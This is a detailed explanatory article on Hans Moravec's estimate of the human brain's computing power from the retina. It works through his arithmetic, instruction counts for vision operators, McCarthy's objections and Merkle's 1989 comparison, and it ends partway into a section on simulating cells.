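# Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power from the retina

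## What the retina does and how its work can be counted in computer operations

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into signals for the brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used it to estimate how fast a computer must run to match the human brain. Engineers had already written programs that do part of the retina's job, finding edges and movement in an image. Moravec used the number of computer instructions those programs needed to estimate the retina's computing power, then scaled that estimate up to the whole brain.

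Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, needed only a few sentences for the calculation, which comes down to one line:

1,000,000 image points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions per point × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

The first three numbers multiply to 10^9 instructions per second, which is the estimate for the retina. The figure of 100 instructions came from Moravec's experience with robot vision. The 100,000 is the ratio of brain to retina, which he took in 1998 from the volumes of the two organs. Multiplying the retina estimate by this ratio gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. In 1988 he had used a smaller ratio and got about 10^13.

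### From light to the optic nerve

Anatomists sort the retina's neurons into five classes. Photoreceptors absorb light and pass a signal to bipolar cells, which pass it to ganglion cells. The long fibers, or axons, of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve and carry the retina's output. The other two classes carry signals sideways. Horizontal cells connect neighboring photoreceptors and adjust the signals they pass on, and amacrine cells do similar work where bipolar cells meet ganglion cells.

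Moravec estimated that the retina has about 100 million neurons (10^8) and the optic nerve a million fibers (10^6). Both figures have held up as round numbers. *Variability in Retinal Neuron Populations and Associated Variations in Mass Transport Systems* (Zouache, 2022) gives approximately 100 million photoreceptors and one million ganglion-cell axons. With about one fiber for every hundred photoreceptors, the optic nerve cannot carry the raw image point by point, so the retinal layers between the photoreceptors and the nerve have to condense it.

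Rods, the photoreceptors for dim light, make up about 95 percent of the 10^8 photoreceptors, by Zouache's account. The rest are cones, which serve color and sharp daylight vision. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports the neuroscientist Stephen Baccus's suggestion that for bright light it may make more sense to count only the roughly five million cones. Anyone who compares brain and retina by number of neurons therefore has to decide whether to count the rods.

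The hundred-to-one ratio is also an average, and local ratios vary greatly. In the preprint *Connectome of a human foveal retina*, Kim, Packer and colleagues (2025) mapped the cells in a patch 180 micrometers wide from the human fovea, the small central region of sharpest vision. They found the terminals of 313 cones and 24 rods, along with 268 horizontal cells, 912 bipolar cells, 293 amacrine cells and 599 ganglion cells. The ganglion cells, which are the retina's output neurons, outnumber the cones there by almost two to one. Most are midget ganglion cells, with 256 of the ON type, which respond to a spot brighter than its surroundings, and 280 of the OFF type, which respond to a darker one, or nearly one of each type per cone. Moravec's million "image points" are therefore a million output lines, some of which cover the same place in the image. His arithmetic still holds because he assigned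 100 instructions to each line rather than to each place.

The five classes also divide into smaller types. *Cell Atlas of The Human Fovea and Peripheral Retina* lists 54 probable types of neuron, 25 of them amacrine cells. This variety suggests that the retina may compute more than edges and motion.

### Edges and motion as arithmetic

Moravec measures the retina's work in detections. Each detection registers an edge or a movement at one place in the image at one moment. According to his essay *ripples and puddles*, dozens of neurons contribute to each detection, and detections occur about ten times a second at each of the million points in the image.

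Edge detection starts from a center-surround operation, which compares the light at a spot with the light around it. In the retina, horizontal cells produce the surround. They send inhibition sideways, as Kim and colleagues describe, so that light on a cell's neighbors counteracts light on the cell itself. A program can get a similar effect by subtraction. For example, in a small image that is dark on the left and bright on the right, it can subtract the average of the eight neighboring values from the value at each point in the middle row.

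| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Middle row | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Bottom row | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Result for middle row | – | 0 | −15 | +15 | 0 | – |

In column 2, the point and all its neighbors have the value 10, so the result is zero. In column 3, the point has five neighbors at 10 and three at 50. Their average is 200 / 8 = 25, so the result is 10 − 25 = −15. In column 4, the point has three neighbors at 10 and five at 50. Their average is 280 / 8 = 35, so the result is 50 − 35 = +15. The end columns have no result because they lack neighbors on one side.

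The result is zero wherever the image is uniform and changes from negative to positive across the edge. Adding 100 to every value in the grid would change none of the results, so the operation discards overall brightness and keeps local contrast. Having two populations of cells is useful partly because a neuron cannot fire a negative number of times. An ON cell can signal the +15 and an OFF cell the −15. The program can then use a threshold to detect edges. If it counts any result above 10 or below −10 as an edge, it finds only the one between columns 3 and 4.

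One such result takes seven additions, one division and one subtraction. The computer also has to fetch nine values from memory, compare the result with the threshold and store the answer, which makes about twenty instructions. Moravec's figure of 100 instructions is about five times that, but it describes working robot-vision programs rather than a simplified example with a perfectly clean edge.

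Detecting motion requires some memory of the previous image. For example, a bright spot of value 50 on a background of 10 might move from point A to the neighboring point B between one image and the next. A program can multiply the earlier value at A by the present value at B, then subtract the earlier value at B times the present value at A. This gives 50 × 50 − 10 × 10 = 2,400. A spot moving from B to A gives −2,400, so the sign shows the direction. The result is zero if the spot stays at A (50 × 10 − 10 × 50) or if the whole scene brightens at once from 10 to 50 (10 × 50 − 10 × 50). A cruder program could subtract the earlier value at a single point from the present one, which would detect a change but not its direction. Moravec's description of the signal in each fiber, "light intensity differences over space or time," is loose enough to cover either method.

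### Instructions and floating-point operations

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very small step. His *Rise of the Robots* gives the examples of adding two 10-digit numbers and storing the result at a specified location in memory. He estimated the retina's computing power at 1,000 MIPS and the whole brain's at 100 million MIPS.

Later reviews mostly use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number consists of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and a floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. Fetching, storing and comparing do not count, so the edge calculation above takes nine floating-point operations but about twenty instructions.

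The number of floating-point operations per instruction depends on the program and the machine. Many modern processors can carry out many floating-point operations with a single instruction, while a simple processor with no floating-point circuitry needs many instructions for one floating-point multiplication. A factor of two or three hardly matters in an estimate made in powers of ten, but a factor of ten or more would. Carlsmith, whose literature survey collects figures in several units, writes that he has not investigated how they compare with FLOP/s. It is safest to treat 10^9 instructions per second and 10^9 FLOP/s as roughly equal, and to ignore the difference between, say, 10^9 and 3 × 10^9.

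A rating in MIPS is the speed of a general-purpose computer that could imitate the brain's performance on a given task. It does not imply that the brain executes instructions, and it changes with the task. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the human capacity for general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, but thought that imitating the same human would take 100 million MIPS. He likewise rated Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, at 3 million MIPS for processing chess moves, which it did on special-purpose chips, but at only about 1,000 MIPS for general work.

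Neither unit measures memory or the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, and a shortage of either can leave a fast processor idle. Moravec estimated the brain's memory separately. He allowed one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, for a total of 100 million megabytes.

### The functional and mechanistic methods

Carlsmith calls Moravec's approach the functional method. It takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, finds how much computation the machine uses, and scales that amount up to the whole brain. The mechanistic method estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's neurons and synapses closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. Carlsmith's own mechanistic estimate assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and 1 to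 100 floating-point operations per signal. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and the models of individual neurons that he considers fall in the same range.

The methods give very different figures for the retina. The retina estimate spreads 10^9 instructions per second over 10^8 neurons, which is ten instructions per neuron per second, or one for each image. Carlsmith's neuron models need between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s for 10^8 neurons. The upper figure is as large as Moravec's estimate for the entire brain. The comparison is only illustrative, since those models describe neurons that fire in discrete pulses and many retinal cells signal with smoothly varying voltages. But it does show that the functional method needs less computation, because a program that finds edges doesn't have to simulate the cells. Moravec was explicit about this for the whole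 brain, where his figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, and meant it for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

The functional method only works where somebody knows what the tissue is for, which a wiring diagram does not show. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

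Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019) that the retina is probably the best understood part of the brain. An experimenter can control the input exactly, because it is an image, and knows that the output matters, because it is the brain's only source of visual information. Signals also travel almost entirely in one direction, from the photoreceptors to the optic nerve. None of this holds deep in the brain, and a researcher who records from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, cannot tell which features of the activity serve a function and which are incidental.

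The retina also suited Moravec as a roboticist, because a robot that steers by camera has to find edges and movement too. Programs for this already existed, and he knew how much computation they needed. No comparable program existed for most of what the brain does. An obvious worry about the method is that a part of the brain with such a simple job may be a poor sample of the rest.

### Enough computing, the least computing, and the software

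An estimate of this kind can at best show that some amount of computing is enough, not that less would fail. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. Someone who wants to build another brick bridge across the same river can learn from the count that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better design would need half as many.

In a chart caption in his 1998 chapter, Moravec rates people, animals and machines by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior," which is a claim about the minimum. His evidence supports only the weaker claim that a given amount of computing is enough. If a program detects an edge in 100 instructions, a cleverer programmer might still find a way to do it in 50.

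Meister told Open Philanthropy that he expected human-level AI to need less computing than scaling up from the retina would suggest, because it would use methods better suited to silicon. Synapses are noisy, and the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single variable, probably because one neuron, unlike silicon, could not do so reliably.

The claim that 10^14 instructions per second would be enough to imitate the brain depends on two conditions. The program must do everything the retina does, which includes more than detecting edges and motion. The rest of the brain's tissue must also take no more computation to imitate, per gram or per neuron, than the retina. If either condition fails, the figure could be too low.

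A computer with enough power would still need the software. Programs for edge and motion detection already existed when Moravec made his estimate, and he took his figure of 100 instructions from them. For most of what the brain does, the whole-brain estimate gives the computing power needed to run programs that nobody had written in 1998. Producing such programs can take far more computing than running them, because an AI system that learns from examples has to run over and over during training. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 floating-point operations to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Moravec predicted that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, would do the training and then copy the finished programs into each robot.

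## 1974 to 1988: from counting switches to the first retina estimate

Moravec took up the question in the early 1970s, as a student at Stanford trying to make a computer see. He was working on stereo vision, in which a program judges how far away things are by comparing pictures taken from different positions. His computer was a PDP-10, a mainframe that ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Moravec (2004) wrote in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the machine was far too slow to do even this in real time, so it had to be even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system.

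In *Intelligent Machines*, Moravec (1977) described his program for steering a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera, which needed several minutes of computing for each picture. He often had to process tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change to the program had helped, so one trial could take hours. Many possible improvements, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet, were impractical to try because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100.

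Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly said would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought his colleagues were avoiding the question of computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he blamed wishful thinking and a fear that AI would lose funding if researchers admitted how underpowered their machines were.

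### Counting switches

Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. By his 2004 account, he wrote this up in 1974 and got about 10^12 operations per second. He gave the reasoning in detail in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976).

He needed a unit that would fit both neurons and computers, and he took one from information theory. If a system can move to any of N equally likely next states, and the move takes t seconds, then

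compute power = log2(N) / t bits per second

Moravec proposed that a thing computes to the extent that nobody can predict what it will do next. A rock therefore has no compute power, while a switch with two positions that can flip once a second has a compute power of one bit per second.

For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of them either firing or not firing and able to change about once a millisecond. That is one bit per millisecond for each neuron:

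40 billion neurons × 1,000 changes per second = 4 × 10^13 bits per second

Moravec counted the instructions the PDP-10 could carry out next. In one microsecond it could execute any of 2^5 commands, using any of 2^4 registers and any of 2^18 memory locations. This makes 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits per microsecond, which is 27 million bits per second. He then subtracted 18.5 million because a program can often run its instructions in a different order with the same outcome. He rounded the remaining 8.5 million to 10^7.

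On these figures, the brain is about four million times as powerful as a PDP-10, though Moravec gave the ratio as "about a million." A million machines, each running a million instructions per second, would together run 10^12 instructions per second, which is presumably the figure he remembered in 2004.

The rate of 1,000 changes per second is a neuron's maximum, not its typical rate. In his review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith assumes a rate at least a thousand times lower. Using the maximum raises Moravec's estimate, while counting neurons instead of their far more numerous synapses lowers it. The two choices partly cancel, and Moravec's 4 × 10^13 falls within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15 signals arriving at synapses each second.

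A bigger problem is that Moravec counted switches in the brain but instructions in the computer. His 1976 essay contains the numbers for a like-for-like comparison. If a processor has 100,000 components that can each switch in 100 nanoseconds, its circuits have a computing power of 10^12 bits per second. By this measure, the brain is only 40 times as powerful as the PDP-10. Moravec knew this, and wrote that much of the gap came from the way a general-purpose computer works. In 1977 he suggested that a rewired PDP-10 might match human vision by itself.

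In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) explained that he had compared all the ways of connecting a brain with all the programs a PDP-10 could run. He left out the computer's circuits because rewiring a computer for every new task would take far too long, while writing a program is comparatively easy. The comparison measures how much variety evolution and a programmer each had to work with, not how much useful work a brain or a computer does in a second.

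### An early version of the retina estimate

In his 2004 account, Moravec dated the comparison between the retina and computer vision to the mid-1980s. But he had already made a similar comparison in the 1976 essay, where it comes just before the switching count.

Moravec began with the million fibers of the optic nerve and the ten images a second that the eye can process. He estimated that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, was a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, such as subtracting a local average from each point in an image. If the cortex computes as intensively as the retina through its whole depth, as he assumed, it would apply a thousand operations to each image, or 10,000 a second, each covering a million points.

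An efficient PDP-10 program took at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million-point picture would therefore take 160 seconds. Multiplying 10,000 operations by 160 seconds gives 1.6 million PDP-10s for human vision. Moravec then cut this to about 100,000, reasoning that a program would not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

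These numbers already imply the retina estimate. At a million instructions per second, spending 160 seconds on a million points means 160 instructions per point, close to the 100 he used later. Applying one operation to ten images a second would take 1.6 × 10^9 instructions per second, compared with his 1988 estimate of 10^9. In 1976, however, he went straight on to the cortex, whose work was much less well understood.

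In 1978 Moravec presented the two methods as agreeing. The visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so 100,000 computers for vision implied a million for the whole brain. But he mistakenly converted 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour, when the correct figure is 36 million. With that corrected, vision needs 1.2 million computers and the whole brain 12 million. Both whole-brain totals are within a factor of four of the four million from the switching count, so the two methods still roughly agree. This agreement isn't strong evidence, though, because the vision estimate could change by a factor of ten and still match.

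### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy answered within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that current ideas in AI might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if somebody programmed them well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

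He then argued from Moravec's own numbers that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture, however slowly. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each come to 160,000 seconds, or almost two days, for one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and the newer KL-10 would need 32,000 seconds, about nine hours.

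This is a good objection, because a slow computer with enough memory and time can do anything a fast one can, so speed could not be the only thing missing. Nobody knew which thousand operations to apply. But Moravec's practical complaint is still valid, because a researcher who does not know the right program has to try many, which is impractical at two days per picture.

The objection also doesn't change the size of the estimate, because a figure for the computing power that vision needs can be correct even if nobody has the program. McCarthy's claim that existing computers were fast enough does contradict the estimate, but he gave no calculation to support it.

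### The calculation in *Mind Children*

By the mid-1980s, computers in AI and robotics laboratories still ran at about 1 MIPS, although they had become much cheaper. Moravec decided to set out his argument more rigorously in a book, *Mind Children* (1988). McCarthy read the manuscript in 1986 and complained in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* that many of its ideas for building extremely small computers involved wishful thinking.

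For the book, Moravec started from what the retina does. He divided the visual field into a million patches, one for each fiber of the optic nerve. Each fiber carries the results of edge and motion detection for its patch. The number of patches is the most reliable figure in the calculation because anatomists can count the fibers.

He then assumed ten detections per patch per second, because people cannot distinguish separate images that arrive faster than about ten a second. He added a caveat, which Carlsmith quotes from page 59, that people can still see a light flickering at the frame rate until it reaches about 50 flashes per second. In 1976 Moravec had dealt with this in a parenthesis, assigning fast flicker to "special operators."

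The limit of ten images a second describes what a person can tell apart, which depends on the brain as well as the eye. If people can see a light flicker 50 times a second, the retina must be sending signals that change at least that fast. Updating every patch 50 times a second would raise the retina estimate to 5 × 10^9. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle used a still higher rate in a similar 1989 calculation, *Brain limits*. He assumed 100 additions for each center-surround operation and 100 operations a second, which gives 10^10 additions per second for the retina. The choice of rate can therefore change the estimate by a factor of ten.

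At 100 calculations per detection and Moravec's own rate of ten detections per second, the estimate is 1,000 calculations per second for each fiber and 10^9 for the whole retina.

### Counting results

Moravec was now counting the results that the retina delivers and estimating how much computation a program needs to produce each one. Unlike the switching count, this calculation did not use the number of neurons in the retina or their switching speed. If anatomists found that the retina had twice as many neurons as they thought, the switching count for the retina would double, but the retina estimate would stay at 10^9. If physiologists discovered that the same neurons also compute something besides edges and motion, only the retina estimate would rise.

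In a computer both counts are known, and they can be far apart. Carlsmith's example is the V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a billion clock cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so that estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Moravec's figures for the PDP-10 show a similar gap, with 10^12 bits per second for the circuits and about 10^7 for the programmable machine.

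No one knows whether the same gap exists in the brain. In *Mind Children*, Moravec gave reasons to expect that a computer could sometimes do the same work with less computation, because evolution worked under limits that engineers do not face. Neurons switch slowly and signal inaccurately, which rules out some solutions that are easy for computers. He also argued that the human genome, at 10^10 bits, holds too little information to specify the wiring of many of the brain's 10^14 synapses.

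One advantage of the switching count is that it includes every neuron, whatever its function, while the retina estimate covers only the functions that Moravec included in his account of the retina.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec multiplied the retina estimate by 10,000 to get 10^13 calculations per second for the whole brain. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) compared these figures with the Cray 2, a leading supercomputer that performed about a billion computations per second. One Cray 2 could match a retina, and matching a brain would take ten thousand. The New York Review of Books, in its review of *Mind Children*, reported a smaller gap, with the brain a thousand times as powerful as the most powerful computers and a million times as powerful as those in robotics. If those computers were a Cray 2 and a 1-MIPS robot computer, each multiple would give only 10^12 calculations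 per second for the brain.

The factor of 10,000 is hard to explain. In 2004 Moravec wrote that he had scaled up "by neuron count," but did not give the counts. The table shows the retina estimate of 10^9 multiplied by the ratios that follow from his other writings and from Merkle's.

| Source of the counts | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the retina | Ratio | Whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
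| Moravec, 1978, count used for switching | 40 billion | 20 million | 2,000 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1978, count for near-human animals | 100 billion | 20 million | 5,000 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 billion | 100 million | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Merkle, low end | 10 billion | 100 million | 100 | 10^11 |
| Merkle, high end | 1 trillion | 100 million | 10,000 | 10^13 |

None of Moravec's own pairs gives a factor of 10,000. The closest gives 5,000, which rounds up to 10,000 if he was working in powers of ten. He may instead have used a higher count for the brain, as Merkle did at the top of his range. Or Moravec may have compromised between the neuron ratio of 1,000 and the volume ratio of 100,000 that he adopted later, since 10,000 is midway between them in powers of ten. His 2004 account doesn't mention a compromise, and the origin of the factor is unsettled.

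The scaling step also depends on neuron counts, which the retina calculation had not used. With Moravec's 1998 counts, the whole-brain estimate would have been 10^12, the same figure he had reached in the 1970s by counting switches.

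## The robot-vision cost behind the number: about 100 instructions per detection

The first two factors in the retina estimate, a million fibers and ten images a second, describe human eyesight. Moravec took the third, 100 instructions per detection, from his experience with computer programs for robot vision. It does not appear to be based on any published timing test.

Moravec repeated the figure for years in slightly different words. *The Senses Have no Future* (1997) gives "about 100 computer operations" for each edge or motion detection, *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) gives about 100 instructions, and *ripples and puddles* gives "over 100 calculations" in an efficient program. None of the three names a program, a computer or a test image. In 2004, Moravec wrote only that, for the calculation in *Mind Children*, he had compared the retina's known function with "roughly equivalent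 computer vision steps."

Moravec (2000) once gave a higher figure, writing in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that a well-coded program needs "a few hundred" instructions per detection. He still put the retina at just "over 1,000 MIPS," though ten million detections a second at 300 instructions each would take 3,000 MIPS. That should have tripled the whole-brain estimate to 3 × 10^14 instructions per second, but he left it at almost 10^14. A factor of three is tolerable in an estimate made in powers of ten. Moravec evidently meant the 100 as a round number and saw no need to rework the total when he changed it.

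### The nearest thing to a benchmark

Moravec had plenty of experience with robot vision. His doctoral project at Stanford was the Stanford Cart, a remote-controlled vehicle the size of a card table that sent television pictures to a computer. In his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he explained that he found little worth saving in the laboratory's existing picture-processing software and wrote his own from scratch. An appendix lists the routines, which include the operations that the retina estimate calls for: a high-pass filter (which keeps local contrast and discards overall brightness), an edge operator, and a routine that subtracts one picture from another.

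The list describes what each routine does but doesn't include running times. The filter and the edge operator both take a size as an input, so neither requires a fixed amount of computation per image point.

The cart's obstacle-avoiding program picked out small, distinctive patches in one picture and searched for them in the next, so it did not depend on finding edges. Moravec thought edge finding "expensive and not very effective" in the detailed, textured scenes that a robot meets outside the laboratory. A figure for the computation needed per edge therefore did not come from this program, which made him known in robotics, though it could have come from the library the program was built on.

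The best candidate for a benchmark is the high-pass filter that Moravec timed in 1976. It took 10 seconds or more per picture, or about 160 instructions per point, assuming the computer ran a million instructions per second. The PDP-10 was probably slower. *1960 – Stanford Cart*, a history of the vehicle on the Cyberneticzoo website, puts the processor at about 0.65 million instructions per second. At that speed it would run 6.5 million instructions in 10 seconds, or 99 for each of the picture's 65,536 points.

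This is very close to 100, but nothing in Moravec's writings connects the two figures. He described the 10 seconds as a minimum and didn't give the size of the area the filter averaged over. The timing does show that 100 instructions per point was a realistic figure for a simple operation on the computer he knew best.

### Counting operations at one image point

Another way to test the figure is to count the steps in methods that vision programmers of the period used. Comparing one point with its eight neighbors, as in the earlier grid of 10s and 50s, took 20 instructions, including nine for arithmetic and nine fetches.

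The same count works for a larger square, or mask. If the mask is n points wide, the program needs n² arithmetic operations and n² fetches, plus the comparison and the store:

instructions = 2n² + 2

A 5-by-5 mask takes 52 instructions and a 7-by-7 mask takes exactly 100. Doubling the width of the mask roughly quadruples the number of instructions. The program can give each point its own weight, so that near neighbors count for more than distant ones. This adds a multiplication and an extra fetch for every point, which raises the count for the 5-by-5 mask from 52 instructions to 102.

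The Sobel operator, a standard edge detector, also uses a 3-by-3 square. It adds the three values to the right of a point, counting the middle one twice, and subtracts the same sum for the left. It then does the same for the rows above and below, and combines the two results. At column 3 of the earlier grid, the right side gives 50 + 100 + 50 = 200 and the left gives 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, for a difference of 160. The rows above and below are identical, so the vertical difference is zero. The whole operation takes 27 instructions if the two differences are combined by adding their sizes, which avoids a slow square root. The result is also 160 at column 4, so producing a line one point wide requires further comparisons.

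Moravec's interest operator chose patches for the cart to track. For each small square window, it summed the squared differences between neighboring points in each of four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals). The smallest of the four sums was the window's score. The operator kept a window only if none of the 24 others that overlapped or touched it had a higher score.

A 3-by-3 window contains six horizontal pairs of neighbors, six vertical pairs and four along each diagonal, or 20 in all. Subtracting the values in each pair, squaring the differences and adding the squares for each direction takes 56 arithmetic operations. Finding the smallest of the four sums takes three comparisons, and checking the other windows takes 24. With nine fetches and a store, the total is 93 operations.

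That is close to 100, but the operator does a different job from the retina's. It responds best to corners. Moravec designed it to reject simple edges because one stretch of an edge looks like any other, so a program cannot tell which part it is tracking. On the earlier grid, a window over columns 2 to 4 has a horizontal sum of 4,800 and diagonal sums of 3,200, but its vertical sum is zero, so its score is zero.

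Detecting motion can take fewer instructions than detecting edges. Subtracting a point's earlier brightness from its present brightness and checking whether the change is large takes about six instructions. The earlier method of multiplying values at two neighboring points takes nine for movement along one line, and it also gives the direction. Neither is reliable in a noisy picture. A more reliable program compares a 3-by-3 patch from the earlier image with nine possible positions in the present one, adding up the squared differences at each. This takes 234 arithmetic operations and 277 instructions in total.

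| Method, for one point or window | Arithmetic | Fetching, storing and comparing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center-surround, 3 by 3 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Center-surround, 5 by 5 | 25 | 27 | 52 |
| Center-surround, 7 by 7 | 49 | 51 | 100 |
| Center-surround, 9 by 9 | 81 | 83 | 164 |
| Sobel edge operator | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Interest operator, 3-by-3 window | 56 | 37 | 93 |
| Interest operator, 6-by-6 window | 326 | 64 | 390 |
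| Brightness change at one point | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Direction of motion along one line | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Matching a 3-by-3 patch in nine positions | 234 | 43 | 277 |

These counts assume that the program fetches each value only once and recalculates everything at every point. They leave out the work of stepping through the picture and working out where each value sits in memory. That work was considerable on the PDP-10, which packed six points of a picture with 64 shades of gray into each word of memory, so the program had to extract each one. Moravec recalled that 1-MIPS computers took seconds just to scan an image. For a 256-by-256 picture, each second at that speed amounts to about 15 instructions per point.

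If this overhead doubles the count, a 5-by-5 mask takes about 100 instructions and the Sobel operator about 50. Moravec's 100 is therefore a reasonable middle figure for detecting an edge with some allowance for noise. The choice of method affects the retina estimate much more than the exact instruction count does. A bare 3-by-3 mask would put the estimate at 2 × 10^8 instructions per second, while patch matching would put it at nearly 3 × 10^9.

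### What clever programming does to the count

A good programmer can use far fewer instructions than the table lists. To average a large area around every point, for example, a program can keep a running total for each column of the mask and one for the whole mask, rather than add up the whole area each time. When the mask moves one step to the right, the program updates the entering column's total by adding one new point and subtracting an old one. It then adds that to the mask's total and subtracts the total of the column that leaves. This takes about 14 instructions per point for a mask of any size, including the final comparison and store, compared with the table's 100 for the 7-by-7 filter.

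The timing of the interest operator suggests that Moravec saved work in similar ways. He reported that the whole process took about 75 milliseconds on a picture of 260 by 240 points. By then he was using a KL-10, which by McCarthy's figures was five times as fast as the older PDP-10, or about 3 MIPS. It could run roughly 240,000 instructions in 75 milliseconds, or only about four per point.

The operator managed this partly by examining only some of the points. Moravec ran it on a half-size copy of the image, which has a quarter as many points, and spaced the windows half a window apart. That leaves about 7,000 windows, at about 35 instructions each instead of the 93 in the table. A program can save that much by calculating each difference once for all the windows that share it, and by dropping a window as soon as it finds a neighbor with a higher score. Moravec wrote these inner steps in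 assembly language, the most direct way to control a processor.

Careless or convenient programming increases the number of instructions needed. In 1976 Moravec estimated that the same vision routines would need 10 to 100 times as much computing in interpreted Lisp, the favorite language of AI researchers. On that basis, 100 machine-language instructions become 1,000 to 10,000, and the retina estimate rises to 10^10 to 10^11. He saw this as a trade between the programmer's time and the computer's, since the Lisp program would be much easier to write.

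Moravec's later work included a larger reduction in computation. From the 1980s, his laboratory combined many noisy sensor readings into maps of a robot's surroundings. Three-dimensional maps seemed out of reach until 1992, when, as Moravec wrote, the group found "economies of scale and other tricks" that cut the computation they needed a hundredfold. Mapping was more complicated than finding an edge and left more room for improvement, but an estimate made in 1991 from the best existing code would have been 100 times too high. The figure of 100 instructions per detection also comes from programs that happened to exist.

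### The picture that the program starts from

Moravec's comparison also gives the program an easier starting point than the retina has. His program receives a video picture with about a million points, one for each optic nerve fiber, while the retina starts from about 100 million photoreceptors.

Adding up the signals from all the photoreceptors once would take about 100 additions per fiber for each image. A program that started from the photoreceptors would therefore need as many additions to condense the image as Moravec allowed instructions for the whole detection. In daylight the added work is much smaller, because there are only about five cones per fiber. For dim light, when the rods take over, the retina estimate should perhaps be two or three times as high, which is no more than the difference between Moravec's "100" and his "few hundred."

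### Merkle's version of 1989

Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* estimates that the retina performs 10^10 additions per second. It treats the center-surround operation as typical of what ganglion cells do and allows 100 additions for each operation. These are "analog adds," meaning additions of continuously varying signals, so the estimate may not be the independent support for the figure of 100 instructions that it first appears to be.

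He used a count of 10^10 to 10^12 neurons for the brain, 100 to 10,000 times as many as in the retina. From this he estimated that the brain performs 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, which he described as in good agreement with Moravec's estimate.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. Merkle's estimate for the retina is ten times Moravec's, because he used a rate of 100 per second instead of ten. If the brain has 10^11 neurons, the middle of his range, his brain-to-retina ratio is 1,000, a tenth of the one Moravec used in *Mind Children*. These differences cancel, so both calculations give 10^13. With Moravec's ratio, Merkle would have gotten 10^14. His range of 10^12 to 10^14 is also wide enough to include almost any estimate then in circulation.

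They do share the figure of 100. For the cost and the rate, Merkle cites a private communication from Tom Binford, a vision researcher at Stanford. Binford and Moravec knew each other well. In 1976 Moravec listed Binford among the people who supplied ideas and data for his essay, and in his thesis he credited Binford with maintaining the free atmosphere of the Stanford laboratory. Merkle also thanks Moravec for comments, along with Irwin Sobel, for whom the Sobel operator is named.

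So the second figure of 100 came from the same small circle as the first. Merkle evidently didn't copy Moravec's calculation, since he used a different rate and a different unit. In the center-surround counts above, about half the instructions are arithmetic, so 100 additions, the arithmetic in a 10-by-10 mask, correspond to about 200 instructions. Binford was well qualified to judge how much computation such an operation takes. But later readers can't check a private remark, and he and Moravec may have been passing on the same rule of thumb. Merkle's version is best counted as a second expert opinion that 100 was about right.

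### What it would cost to simulate the cells

Merkle presented two other figures alongside his retina figure, neither based on computer vision. For the first, he counted synapses. About 10^15 synapses, each handling ten impulses a second, perform 10^16 synapse operations per second.

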